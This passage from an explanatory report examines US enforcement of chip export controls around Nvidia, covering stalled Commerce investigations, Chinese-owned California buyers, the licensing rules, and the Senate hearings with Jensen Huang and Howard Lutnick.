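Sixty stalled investigations would be less than 2% of that estimated caseload. The real caseload may be smaller, because agents share cases and not every investigator works in the field, but even if it were only 1,000, the stalled cases would make up 6%. BIS could have dropped all of them and still reported more indictments, most of which may have nothing to do with chips.

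The penalties also came from older work. Cadence, which accounted for most of the civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, had stopped the sales in question by early 2021. If officials halted a civil investigation in 2025, the missing fine would probably not lower BIS's totals until about 2029 or 2030. By then the five-year statute of limitations could have expired for many of the shipments.

Other evidence shows that the halt was not complete. The undercover work in the New Jersey warehouse, the ALX Solutions and Tampa charges, and the inspection in the Supermicro case all date from 2025 and involved Nvidia chips.

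One possible explanation is that cases moved ahead once federal prosecutors were involved, while inquiries still within Commerce were easier to stall. This would fit the agents' reported decision to go to the FBI. Another is that officials were willing to pursue small shell companies but hesitated to pursue large customers with direct ties to Nvidia, such as Megaspeed. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and supervisors may simply have kept the cases with the best evidence.

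### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News also investigated Nvidia's customers and reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on November 25, that at least two buyers based in California had Chinese owners. This reporting has a firmer basis than the allegations of interference because reporters worked from dozens of corporate filings and court records.

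One is RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, it is an Nvidia preferred partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips and technical support. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, and its chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. In its filings, Nvidia counts RiCloud's purchases as domestic sales. The other company is Aivres. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reported that some of the chips were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia, but that the US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

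Nvidia can lawfully sell chips inside the United States to a company with Chinese owners, because a domestic sale is not an export. The exception is a seller that knows the buyer will export them illegally. The Entity List would not have stopped the sales either, since it covers only foreign parties. What the buyer could do next without a license depended on the transaction. Under the rules in force until November 19, 2026:

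- It could rent out computing power over the internet to a customer in Malaysia.
- It could normally ship servers to an independent Malaysian company, whether as a sale or a lease, if it knew of no prohibited user or use.
- It needed a license to ship them to a data center in Malaysia that belonged to its Chinese parent.
- It needed a license to send them to China by any route.

The reported leases and sales could all belong to the first two categories. To show a violation, investigators would have to establish who received the chips and what the California company knew. BIS would have had no export filing for the original sales, as with Hsu's first order from Lenovo.

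On December 4, CBS News reported in *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* that an Nvidia partner works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. That is a reason to look more closely at the partner, but working with a blacklisted entity is not automatically illegal. BIS would need evidence that the partner supplied one of those entities with something subject to the EAR, or helped someone else do so.

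US officials had already pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, went further in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. They argued that Nvidia could not delegate responsibility for these checks, and cited BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information, does not protect a company from liability. That argument matters most for sales through partners, because Nvidia may know its immediate buyer well without knowing where the chips end up.

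### The Senate questions Huang and calls Lutnick

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, he acknowledged at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

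Much of the hearing concerned Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that the relationship began in the second half of 2024 and continued into early 2026, and that he had read reports of Megaspeed's alleged smuggling as early as May 2025, according to Repocharts.

The May 2025 date could matter legally. A press report linking a customer to smuggling is a red flag, although it does not prove the smuggling and reading it does not necessarily amount to knowledge under the EAR. Investigators would want to know what Nvidia did to check Megaspeed after that month and how many chips Nvidia kept supplying. At about the same time, Nvidia was publicly dismissing reports of chip smuggling.

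Senators from both parties also wanted to know what the government had done. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. Warren, its senior Democrat, said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Mark Warner raised Nvidia investments held by Lutnick and his family, and Huang said he did not know about them. Nobody has publicly linked those investments to a decision in a particular case.

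The White House initially told Lutnick not to testify, according to three people cited in EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia's China-Related Chips* (2026). Scott threatened a subpoena, and Lutnick then agreed to a closed session, Lotz (2026) reported on December 2 in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*. The next day, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on December 17. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear.

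Lawmakers want Lutnick to explain why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators, Mollman reported. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. Others have suggested taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls, removing him from office or withholding money from his department. Withholding money could backfire if the cuts affected the agents whose cases had stalled.

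Lutnick may decline to discuss Megaspeed because the criminal inquiry is still open. He could more easily say how many Nvidia-related investigations BIS opened, closed and transferred in 2025, and who approved each closure. That information would reveal little about any suspect, and the committee could check it against BIS's case files and the FBI's record of what it received. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so they will be able to demand the files if he does not provide the information.
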